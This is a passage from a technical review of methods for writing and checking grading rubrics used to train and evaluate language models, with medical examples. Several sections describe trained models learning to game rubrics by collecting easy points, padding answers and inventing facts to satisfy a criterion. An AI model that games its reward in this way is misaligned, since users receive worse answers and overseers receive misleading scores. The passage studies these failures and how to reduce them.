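Tkachenko and colleagues argue for using the fewest criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, because each extra criterion costs money to check and gives the judge another chance to err. They measured how closely the rankings from generated rubrics matched those from expert rubrics on the same answers, with 1 meaning an identical order. The draft rubrics they selected averaged 20.6 criteria and scored 0.364. Adding missing requirements raised the average to 31.0 criteria and the score to 0.395. Removing misleading criteria then lowered the average to 26.7 and raised the score to 0.408. The score rose both when criteria were added and when they were removed,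 which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than their number.

The best rubric size also depends on the task. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics of different sizes. The smallest rubrics, with 5 to 8 constraints, gave the best results on three tests of expert knowledge. On GPQA, for example, the model scored 57.0% with the smallest rubrics and 54.0% with the largest, which had 40 to 50 constraints. The largest rubrics did slightly better than the smallest on three search tasks, but the trend was uneven, and on one search task a medium size scored eight points below the smallest.

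More criteria seem safer when a judge only compares finished work than when a model is being trained, because the model can learn to collect points from the easy criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that a judge comparing finished, generated images agreed with people's preferences 69.8% of the time with one rubric per example and 74.4% with twenty.

A rubric with too few criteria misses dangerous omissions, while one with too many tends to teach the model to write long answers that cover everything briefly. For the calf question, seven criteria may be enough. Adding "Recommends drinking water" and "Recommends comfortable shoes on future flights" would give the model two easy ways to earn points.

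### Labels or numbers for importance

A rubric generator can mark a criterion's importance with a label such as "essential" or with a number. Gunjal and colleagues had their generator produce both but used the labels in their experiments. In the version that added up points, they converted essential criteria to 1.0, important ones to 0.7 and optional ones to 0.3. Labels are easier to review, since a doctor can say whether a same-day examination is essential but would struggle to justify a weight of 4 rather than 5. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* instead divides criteria into hard rules, which an acceptable answer must follow, and qualities that an answer can have to varying degrees.

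Letting the model choose rubric weights for each question seems to bring little benefit. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compares generated weights with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point in either direction.

Weights offer only limited protection against rewarding an answer that omits the most important advice. In the calf rubric, an answer that leaves out the same-day examination but meets every other positive criterion and avoids the fault earns 15 of the 20 available points, or 0.75. With equal weights it would earn five out of six, or 0.83. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the consensus score fell from 26.0 to 25.3 after the separate criteria were reweighted.

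### Criteria for what an answer must avoid

If a rubric lists only desirable content, harmful additions don't lower the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding a recommendation for an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points. The paper then added a failure clause to each group of criteria, which removes the group's credit if the answer does something harmful. With these clauses, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The benefit after training was smaller, with a consensus score of 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them.

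Wording matters here too, because a judge or a program can easily get a double negative backwards. Gunjal and colleagues call these criteria "pitfalls", and their generation prompt asks for wording such as "Does not mention..." with a negative weight. But in the version that adds up points, they gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, stating that they assumed the criteria described good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. One published pitfall, for a question about treating excess acid in the blood, is met when an answer does not mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. If a program adds 0.9 whenever the judge marks this criterion as met, it rewards answers for leaving out the warning.

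*MetaRubric* (2026) avoids the confusion by using a separate field to mark each criterion as desired or undesirable behaviour. Its severity labels also include "contraindication" for things an answer must not do. In the calf rubric, the fault is written plainly as saying that waiting is safe, and its weight is negative.

### What happened when researchers removed parts of the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested several of these choices together by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, using rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers. They scored the results on 1,000 other questions.

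| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Complete rubric | 37.2% |

They conclude that a broader range of criteria gives the model more to learn from, and that labels and pitfalls make little difference. They attribute the pitfalls' small effect to the difficulty of writing good ones, which requires anticipating the model's most common or serious mistakes and often takes human intuition and specialist knowledge. The generator's pitfalls may have been too vague or irrelevant to penalise bad answers. The confusing wording may also have contributed.

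These differences are small. Elsewhere the paper reports 35.9% for what appears to be the same recipe as the complete rubric, 1.3 points below the figure in this test, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 1.6-point advantage of rubrics without labels is therefore weak evidence that labels do harm. Using only essential criteria lowers the score by more, 2.3 points, but HealthBench's scoring favours broad answers. A rare dangerous recommendation would hardly change an average over 1,000 questions, so the experiment does not show that pitfall criteria are useless for safety.

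### How an early error reaches the rubric

Suppose GPT-5.1 classifies the calf question as a routine request for home care. The program would retrieve principles about rest, monitoring and follow-up, and the rubric might reward raising the leg, gentle stretching and a check-up in a week. Even if the judge applied this rubric perfectly and the rewards looked normal, the model could learn to reassure people who may have a clot. Somebody would have to compare the labels or the rubric with the question to find the mistake.

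The procedure has some protection against this. The urgency label contributes only about four of the 23 principles, so a secondary label for emergency triage could bring back the advice to seek care. GPT-5.1 also rereads the question when it writes the criteria, and the warning about mismatched principles allows it to disregard the wrong ones. But because the same model performs both steps, it may well miss the clot again if it missed it during classification.

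Errors toward too much caution teach different habits. The rubric will reward alarming advice if GPT-5.1 labels an ordinary muscle strain as an emergency, and hedging if it decides that only an examination could settle a question the user has already answered.

A missing principle does more damage than a single wrong label. For example, if physicians had not added a task type for surgery and other procedures, any question about a wound after surgery might have been classified as home care, and its rubric could have lacked the warning signs of a complication. GPT-5.1 could still have added those signs, but from its own knowledge rather than from the physicians' principles.

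*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) limits such additions in a similar procedure for models that operate computer screens. The generator keeps the retrieved rubric unchanged and adds zero to two items, each supported by an explicit phrase or value in the user's instruction. This works for a request to change a particular setting, because the instruction contains most of what the judge needs. But the person with the swollen calf never mentions a clot, so the same rule would keep the most important fact out of the rubric.

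## Adding evidence that the principles do not contain

In the calf example, the information about blood clots had to come from the generator's training. Developers can also give the generator a reference answer, a better and a worse answer to compare, or experts' rubrics for similar questions. They can also merge rubrics from several models, or rewrite the question so that grading the answers takes less outside knowledge.

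### Reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues give the generator each question and a reference answer. They instruct the generator to write criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up, so it has to copy facts from the reference into the rubric. They also tell it that the reference may not be exhaustive.

One published example concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has far too much acid in his blood. His base deficit, a measure of how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate, a base, he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer starts with a standard formula:

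40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

It then recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The reference describes this dose as in line with clinical guidelines, but it names no guideline and does not show how 780 became 150. In condensed form, the resulting rubric is:

| Criterion | Label | Generator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | Essential | 5 |
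| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 4 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 |
| Explains that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too fast, if the patient gets the full 780 mEq | Pitfall | −1 |

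With the label weights that Gunjal and colleagues used to add up points, this rubric totals 5.3 points. An answer that recommends a different dose but earns every other point gets 4.3 points, a reward of 0.81. An answer that repeats the reference's dose can get a reward of 1.0. If the correct dose were 80 mEq or 300 mEq, training would still push the model toward 150 mEq. The judge would be unlikely to catch the mistake, because it only has to check whether the answer contains the stated dose.

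The question also has a problem. The usual equation gives a base deficit of about 23 mEq/L for the patient's pH and bicarbonate level, which would lower the calculated total to about 450 mEq. An answer that pointed this out and recalculated would fail the criterion that requires the steps leading to 780.

A reference also helps only with what it contains. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the reference was a single sentence stating that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The generator still wrote seven criteria, so it had to supply most of their content itself. The question asked about "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of emulsifiers. One criterion, with a weight of 4, required the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility.

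References still seem worth having, since Gunjal and colleagues trained better models with rubrics written from references than with rubrics the same generator wrote without them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses stronger evidence. Its generator receives an existing checklist, which may contain contradictory or wrong items, and an expert-reviewed rubric for the same question that resolves the contradictions. This protects better against false facts, but it requires the expert work that most developers hope to avoid.

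### Which way a negative criterion counts

The last line of the bicarbonate rubric is the pitfall that rewards a missing warning when it counts as +0.9. The generator's own weight of −1 would be correct for that line. But it would penalize correct answers under the boric acid rubric, where one pitfall says that the answer must not apply a rule for ionic compounds to a covalent acid.

| Pitfall | What meets it | Effect of −1 | Effect of +0.9 |
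|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate | Leaving out the warning | Penalises the fault | Rewards the fault |
| Boric acid | Avoiding the mistake | Penalises the correct answer | Rewards the correct answer |

No single sign works for both wordings. Pitfalls make up 13% of the roughly 155,000 criteria in the medical dataset, and someone would have to sort them by wording before a program could score them reliably.

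The bicarbonate pitfall is also conditional, since it concerns answers that give the full 780 mEq. If an answer recommends 150 mEq and omits the warning, it is unclear whether the criterion applies. In the most successful version of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the word "Pitfall", and gives one score from 1 to 10, so it may interpret the criterion as intended. But its instructions are to give a higher score when an answer satisfies all the criteria. Read literally, they favour leaving the warning out.

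### Comparing a better answer with a worse one

*OpenRubrics* replaces the reference with a comparison, in four steps:

1. A model receives a question and a ranked list of answers, often just one better and one worse.
2. It writes hard rules, which restate explicit demands in the question, and more general criteria that explain why the better answer is better.
3. The same model compares the answers using this rubric. The researchers discard the rubric if the result contradicts the original ranking.
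4. They train Qwen3-8B on the surviving rubrics, so that it learns to write a rubric from a question alone.

The fourth step makes the method usable for unlabelled questions. The preference pairs are necessary only while the generator is learning.

In one example, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models preferred an answer that exceeded the limit. The trained generator wrote eight criteria, three of them hard rules, and included the limit among them. The judge then correctly chose the shorter answer.

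The trained generator and judge averaged 70.1 on a set of tests that measure how often a judge picks the better answer. The best comparable 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.7, and Qwen3-8B scored 57.7 when the researchers only prompted it to write a rubric and apply it. Although the system was a much better judge, using its verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised that model's HealthBench score only slightly, from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 when the verdicts came from a competing judge.

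The method is weaker as a source of facts. If both answers recommend the same wrong dose, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and the prompt also excludes names and numbers from the criteria. On the HealthBench questions that Tkachenko and colleagues examined, OpenRubrics also produced shorter rubrics than physicians did, with an average of 7.9 criteria compared with 14.7.

The researchers also produced the medical rankings without human judgments, by having several small open models answer medical questions and using two reward models to pick the best and worst answers. A criterion that explains such a ranking may describe whatever those reward models score highly, including length or confident phrasing. The filter in the third step cannot remove this bias, because it checks the rubric against the same ranking. *CDRRM* (2026) profiles each answer and then writes a rubric to explain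 the differences between the profiles, but its filter has the same limitation.

### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

A developer who already has expert rubrics for some questions can give them to a model as examples when it writes rubrics for other questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on HealthBench. For each new question, an embedding model finds the 20 most similar questions, and Qwen3-14B writes a rubric with those questions and their physician-written rubrics in its prompt.

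Dhole compared the results with physicians' rubrics for the same questions, using a similarity score to decide which criteria matched:

| Measure | No examples | Similar questions' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria that the generated rubric missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria that matched no physician's criterion | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that largely repeated each other | 12.6% | 17.0% |
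| Correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.545 |

Dhole calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the physicians left out. Twenty random examples raised the correlation to 0.466, so about a third of the improvement came from seeing any physicians' rubrics at all, and the rest came from choosing similar questions.

One published example shows what the retrieved rubrics add. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without them as examples, the model wrote ten criteria for this question, five worth a total of 17 points and five worth a total of −17. But the negative criteria all describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so an answer that met every criterion would score zero. The mistake was probably common, since the average score over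 300 test questions was −0.035 with rubrics written without examples and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics.

With retrieved examples, the model wrote more specific criteria about transport and danger signs, and four of its five negative criteria described actual faults. The fifth still takes 10 points from an answer that avoids unsafe treatments. The new rubric also counts the same advice twice, by rewarding advice to transfer the patient and penalising its absence. It omits the physicians' instructions to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and to massage the uterus if bleeding is heavy after the birth. The examples improved the rubric's form and emphasis more than its medical detail.

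Retrieval can also bring in the wrong details. A question about a feverish seven-year-old looks much like one about a feverish seven-week-old, but a rubric written for the older child could reward advice to wait, which could be dangerous for the baby. Dhole did not train a model on the generated rubrics, so the effect of such errors on training is unknown. The method needs no human work for a new question, but somebody must first pay for a set of expert rubrics.

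### Merging several models' rubrics

If one model omits a requirement or adds an unfounded one, another may not make the same mistake. A developer can have several models write rubrics and then keep either the criteria that appear in all of them or every criterion that appears in any of them.

Suppose three models each propose an important criterion 80% of the time and a particular false one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, keeping only the criteria that all three propose retains the important one 51% of the time and the false one 0.1% of the time. Keeping every criterion that any model proposes raises these figures to 99% and 27%. Real models learn from much of the same text, so they share more mistakes than independent models would, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a criterion is correct.

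*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from criteria that three models agree on. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria from the question and, where available, a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removes criteria that contain medical errors, contradict themselves or conflict with the reference, then groups the remaining criteria that mean the same thing. *ConRub-Med* keeps only the groups that include criteria from all three models. The final rubric has at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones about factual correctness and appropriateness.

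Two medical experts compared the consensus rubrics with rubrics from a single generator on 17 questions, without knowing which was which. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-generator criteria. Nearly all the criteria of both kinds were medically valid, so on these questions the consensus procedure mainly removed irrelevant criteria rather than false ones.

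Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 questions with each kind of rubric. The model scored 6.3 on HealthBench Hard before training, 23.6 to 26.0 after training with rubrics from a single generator, and 32.7 after training with consensus rubrics. The higher score with consensus rubrics may not be due to agreement alone, because the consensus procedure also includes the screening by DeepSeek. Each result also comes from a single training run.

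Outside medicine, the model did worse after training with the consensus rubrics than with one generator's rubrics. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 45.3, compared with 80.6 to 82.8. Changes to the scoring later raised the IFEval score to 74.7 and the HealthBench Hard score to 39.0. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can discard a useful criterion that only one or two models produced. In medicine, such a criterion could concern a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

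Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, keep more of what the models propose, in three stages:

1. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a rubric from the question, a reference answer and a list of principles. These principles describe a good rubric, for example that each criterion should test one thing.
2. A model pools the rubrics, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.
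3. A model studies two high-scoring answers and adds harder criteria that could separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

The researchers produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions and tested the stages by training Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 60.9 |
| Adding the principles and reference answer | 63.8 |
| Adding several models | 65.0 |
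| Adding harder criteria | 66.2 |

The reference and principles together contributed more than the extra models did. After further training on selected answers, the model scored 69.3, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the questions Gunjal and colleagues used, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of the gain may come from newer models. GPT-4o wrote the original medical rubrics, and rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a plain prompt were enough to reach 60.9 on Li and colleagues' own questions.

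One of the principles sets a limit of 25 criteria, but the merged medical and writing rubrics average more than 30. HealthBench gives credit for completeness, so it may favour a model that has learned to satisfy long lists of criteria. Adding negative criteria lowered the score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on them.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how a broad rubric affects accuracy. They merged key points from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash into one list per question and rewarded Qwen3-4B for covering them. Coverage rose from 45.9% to 54.6%, but the share of fully supported answers, those with no unsupported statements, fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. The number of factual statements per answer rose from 16 to 36. When they also rewarded answers for being fully supported and for beating the original model's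 answer, coverage was 49.9% and the share of fully supported answers was 27.3%. A rubric that lists points to cover therefore needs a separate check that the model gets them right.

### Rewriting the question

Sometimes a rubric is vague because the question is vague. A request to explain machine learning, for example, has too many good answers for any list of criteria to cover, so the generator can only write something like "Explains the topic accurately", which leaves the judge to decide what is accurate.

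*QUBRIC* shows how having a model narrow the question can fail. One user asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". The model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit of the normal range according to a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline. The rubric then required 916 ng/dL and a mention of the guideline. Each of the four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so their scores were equal and could not be used to favor one answer over another in training.

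The same pattern appeared in two other cases. The rewriting model makes a question look specific by referring to a guideline, glossary or email that does not exist or that nobody supplied. The rubric generator then has no facts to work with, so it writes criteria that reward refusing to answer, and every attempt to help fails. The testosterone case is milder, because the Endocrine Society did publish a testosterone guideline in 2018. But the user had not asked about it, and the rewritten question tested recall of one number instead of judgment about safety.

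QUBRIC avoids this by deciding what the answer should contain before it narrows the question:

1. Four strong models answer the original question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model selects one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario in which they form the only correct core answer. The scenario contains the necessary data and usually limits the answer's length.
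3. A model checks that the key points still answer the question and that the scenario does not give them away. The researchers discard questions that fail.
4. The rubric generator compares a strong model's answer with one from the model they intend to train, and writes criteria about what the weaker answer lacks.
5. The researchers keep only the questions with a pass rate of 20% to 50% for the model they are about to train.

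The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter whose testosterone is 1,450 ng/dL. One criterion requires the answer to rule out natural causes, and another requires it to consider testosterone from outside the body. Of the 13 criteria, 10 distinguished among the four sampled answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 rewritten questions and compared several versions on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard:

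| Training questions | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Original questions | 68.6 |
| Reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Training on the original questions made the model slightly worse than it was before training. Scenarios helped even without key points, so invented references reduced the benefit of narrowing but did not eliminate it. The score also fell to 71.1 when the generator saw only the strong model's answer, and to 69.7 without the filter on pass rates. The full method lowered the IFEval score from 84.0 to 82.3.

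This approach needs no human labels, but the key points come from models and can be wrong. The researchers prioritize questions on which the strong models disagree, and in medicine such disagreement may mean the evidence is unsettled. In that case, rewriting the question to have one correct answer would hide the uncertainty. The filter may also remove questions that the model almost always gets wrong, including some where its mistakes are dangerous.

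The rewritten questions also differ from what users write, since a patient rarely gives a laboratory value and a professional role. The best reply to a vague question may be to ask for more information, so a developer of a medical model would need to keep some vague questions in training, with rubrics that reward asking for the missing facts.

### What each method needs

Developers can also supply evidence when the judge scores an answer. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the judge can run a program. One criterion required at least 15 occurrences of the letter "p". The judge counted them with code and chose the right answer in all six runs, while a judge that only read the text chose the wrong one every time. Counting letters is an easy case, and to check a bicarbonate dose, a judge would also need a reliable medical source.

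The methods below can also be combined, as Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues do when they give several generators a reference answer.

| What the method needs | Example | Human input | Main new source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles only | Lyu and colleagues | Physicians' work on the original rubrics and principles | Facts that the generator gets wrong or forgets |
| A reference answer for each question | Gunjal and colleagues | Expert answers, unless a model writes them | Mistakes in the reference |
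| Preference pairs to train the generator, then only the question | *OpenRubrics* | Existing preference data, some of it from models | Biases in the rankings, and mistakes that both answers share |
| A corpus of expert rubrics | Dhole | Physicians' rubrics for similar questions | Details that do not fit the new question, and repetition |
| Several models that must agree, with references where available | Zhu and colleagues | Any expert-written references | Shared mistakes, and the loss of criteria that only one model noticed |
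| Several models whose criteria are pooled, with a reference answer | Li and colleagues | Any expert-written references | Long rubrics that reward coverage |
| Several models that answer the question before another rewrites it | *QUBRIC* | None for each question | Wrong key points, and questions unlike those of real users |

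## Checking rubrics against expert judgement

A developer with thousands of synthesised rubrics doesn't know how many are wrong. Some tests need no expert labels, but they can't show whether a criterion that requires 150 mEq of bicarbonate is medically sound. Experts can judge that, and they only need to review a sample of the rubrics.

Suppose physicians check 100 rubrics drawn at random from the 16,872 that Lyu and colleagues produced. If they find serious faults in 10, the share of faulty rubrics in the whole set is probably between 6% and 17%. If they find none, the share could still be as high as 3%, or about 500 rubrics. The size of the full set hardly changes these percentages, so a larger set doesn't need a larger sample. But rare kinds of question need their own sample. If emergencies make up 2% of the questions, only about two of the 100 rubrics will be for emergencies.

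### Four measures

Experts can write their own rubrics for the sampled questions, and the developer can count how many criteria these share with the synthesised rubrics. Experts can also choose the better of two answers, and the developer can check whether a judge using the synthesised rubric makes the same choice. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches and defines a measure for each.

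Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred:

Preference accuracy = correct choices / all pairs

A judge would score about 50% by guessing. The other three measures compare the criteria themselves. Suppose there are M human criteria, H of which match at least one generated criterion, and K generated criteria, U of which match no human criterion.

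Suppose a physician writes five criteria for the question about the swollen calf: have the leg examined today, call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness, name a blood clot as a possible cause, don't massage the leg, and ask about earlier clots. A model writes six criteria, three of which match the physician's first three. The other three reward advice to raise the leg, an explanation of how blood slows on long flights, and the use of headings.

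| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric recall | H / M | 3 / 5 = 60% |
| Hallucination rate | U / K | 3 / 6 = 50% |
| Structural F1 | 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − hallucination rate | 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.55 |

These measures count every criterion equally. The model missed the advice against massage, which the user asked about, but this lowers its score no more than missing a minor courtesy would. As in Dhole's comparison, an unmatched criterion can still be sound.

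The results depend heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues count two criteria as a match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers. They used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge this, and human experts agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared rubrics from three newer models with physicians' HealthBench rubrics. F1 was around 0.5 when a model graded similarity on a scale from 0 to 9, and as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same matching instructions.

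### What RubricBench found

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. General chat makes up 36.5% of them, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. The researchers looked for pairs that could easily mislead a judge. They kept a pair if the request combined several demands, if the verdict depended on flaws in the reasoning, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

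Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics from the user's instruction without seeing either answer, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred one. Two people worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated itself, and with the human rubric. These are the accuracies, in percent:

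| Judge | Human minus own | Human rubric | Own rubric | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28.3 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.3 | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 27.3 | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 27.1 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.7 | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.9 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 22.1 | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 |

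Most of the judge models scored about 27 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Writing its own rubric helped DeepSeek-v3.2 a great deal, but it raised the other six judges' scores by only 1.6 to 6.5 points. All seven judges are older than the best models of late 2026, which may write better rubrics.

A separate test suggests that the errors came more from the rubrics than from the judges. Two human annotators compared the answers in 100 random pairs. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini wrote. On the same pairs, Gemini chose correctly 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with its own.

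Using more computation to write rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics per question and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Two rounds of revision changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight. A model that leaves out a requirement once seems to leave it out in most attempts, so sampling more rubrics mainly repeats the same criteria.

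### The criteria that models miss

Across five generation methods, rubric recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and between 54.1% and 76.2% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people selected. This is weak evidence for giving the generator written principles, because the methods also differ in other ways.

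In all the published examples of missed criteria, the human rubric includes a criterion for whether the assistant should do what the user literally requested, while the generated rubric is written as if it should.

- A user wanted code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic and to state which ones it handles. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned, and it led the judge to reject the honest answer.
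- Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric rewarded asking for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that invented a rate of 3% won.
- A third user asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric required a refusal, and the model's rubric rewarded sensory detail.

The same failure appears in the safety pairs, where accuracy with self-generated rubrics fell as low as 25.3%, far worse than guessing. With human rubrics, it was between 88.8% and 95.0%. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In medicine, the equivalent mistake would be a rubric that rewards a precise dose when the patient has not given their weight or a kidney test result.

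### How far the hard selection exaggerates the gap

The 27-point gap was measured on difficult pairs, and the gap on ordinary questions must be smaller. On RewardBench 2, for example, one judge scored 82.3% with the principles that Xie and colleagues inferred, so even a perfect human rubric could add no more than 18 points.

The selection may also be unfair to models. For one filter, the researchers had judge models write evaluations and kept pairs that showed at least two reasoning errors. If the judges made those errors, the benchmark partly consists of questions on which models are known to fail, and no comparable filter removed questions on which the human annotators did well. A fair estimate for everyday use would need a random sample of questions, with human rubrics written in the same way.

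Still, hard pairs matter more in training than their share of ordinary questions suggests, because a model that learns from its rubrics to write long, confident answers will produce more answers whose polish hides a failure.

Later papers sometimes use the benchmark differently. Tkachenko and colleagues scored each answer with a rubric three times and counted a comparison only if the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10. This removed 38% to 54% of the 3,441 comparisons, depending on the method used to write the rubrics. Dropping near-ties is reasonable for measuring how reliable a clear difference is, but it means that each method is tested on a different set of pairs. The result also doesn't cover the many pairs for which a method's rubric barely separates the answers.

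### Coverage, agreement and improvement

A rubric can name the right topics and still score answers badly. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a method for generating rubrics for financial research, counts a match only if the generated criterion also contains the expert's expected value, such as the correct revenue figure. Without that value, the judge has to supply it. By this count, *FinAutoRubric* matched 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria on three benchmarks. Without the value requirement, a competing method called Qworld covered more of the experts' criteria than *FinAutoRubric* on all three, but Qworld's rubrics agreed least with the experts' rubrics about which answers were better.

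Skalnes and colleagues test something closer to training. They take an answer, have a model edit it as little as possible until it meets every generated criterion, and then score the edited answer with the physicians' rubric. Their measure is:

Transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

If an answer met 6 of 10 expert criteria before the edit and 7 afterwards, the transfer is 1/4, or 25%. In the opposite test, the model edits the answer until it fails every generated criterion, and the researchers count how many expert criteria the answer no longer meets.

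The test used 105 HealthBench questions, none from the Hard subset, and answers from GPT-5.6-Terra. Answers edited to fail the generated rubric lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met. Answers edited to pass the generated rubric gained only 11% of the physicians' criteria they had missed when Claude Opus 5 had written the rubric, and the gains with the other two generators' rubrics were not clearly above zero. Edits aimed at the physicians' criteria also raised scores on the generated rubrics only slightly, so a model that improved by the physicians' standard during training might often receive no extra reward for it.

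One likely reason is that a strong model's answers already meet the obvious criteria, which appear in both rubrics, and the criteria they still fail depend more on who wrote the rubric. When the researchers edited an answer to pass one generated criterion it had previously failed, its results on the expert criteria all stayed the same in 82% to 87% of cases. The asymmetry appeared with most of the other answering models tested, though not with Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Editing an answer once is also a much weaker intervention than thousands of training steps. Even so, a developer who only checks that scores from the generated and expert rubrics correlate could approve a rubric that is good for detecting bad answers but offers little guidance for improving good ones.

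### Expert votes on single criteria

Experts can vote on criteria that a model proposes instead of writing rubrics themselves. In *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations from Ant Group, the criteria are mostly questions that a doctor must ask the patient. Models draft them from clinical guidelines and filter out weak ones. Three experts then vote independently to keep or delete each criterion and suggest changes to its wording. The researchers keep criteria that at least two experts voted to keep, then merge duplicates and apply the suggestions.

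To illustrate the effect of the acceptance rule, suppose each expert keeps a sound criterion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and that the experts err independently.

| Rule | Sound criteria kept | False criteria kept |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 1% |

The two-vote rule removes more false criteria than a single reviewer does and keeps more of the sound ones. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the false criteria but discards more than a quarter of the sound ones. A developer could reasonably use the two-vote rule for most criteria and require unanimity for those that state a dose or a deadline for seeking care. As with rubrics merged from several models, the reviewers' errors are not really independent, so the true benefit is smaller.

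Voting is also limited because experts can only delete criteria that a model has proposed. The feedback form allows comments on wording, but the vote does not identify dangers that every draft omitted. ClinAlign's physicians, by contrast, could point out missing checks. Voting on everything is also a lot of work, since putting all of the benchmark's more than 60,000 criteria through the procedure would imply at least 180,000 votes.

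### A ranking test before training

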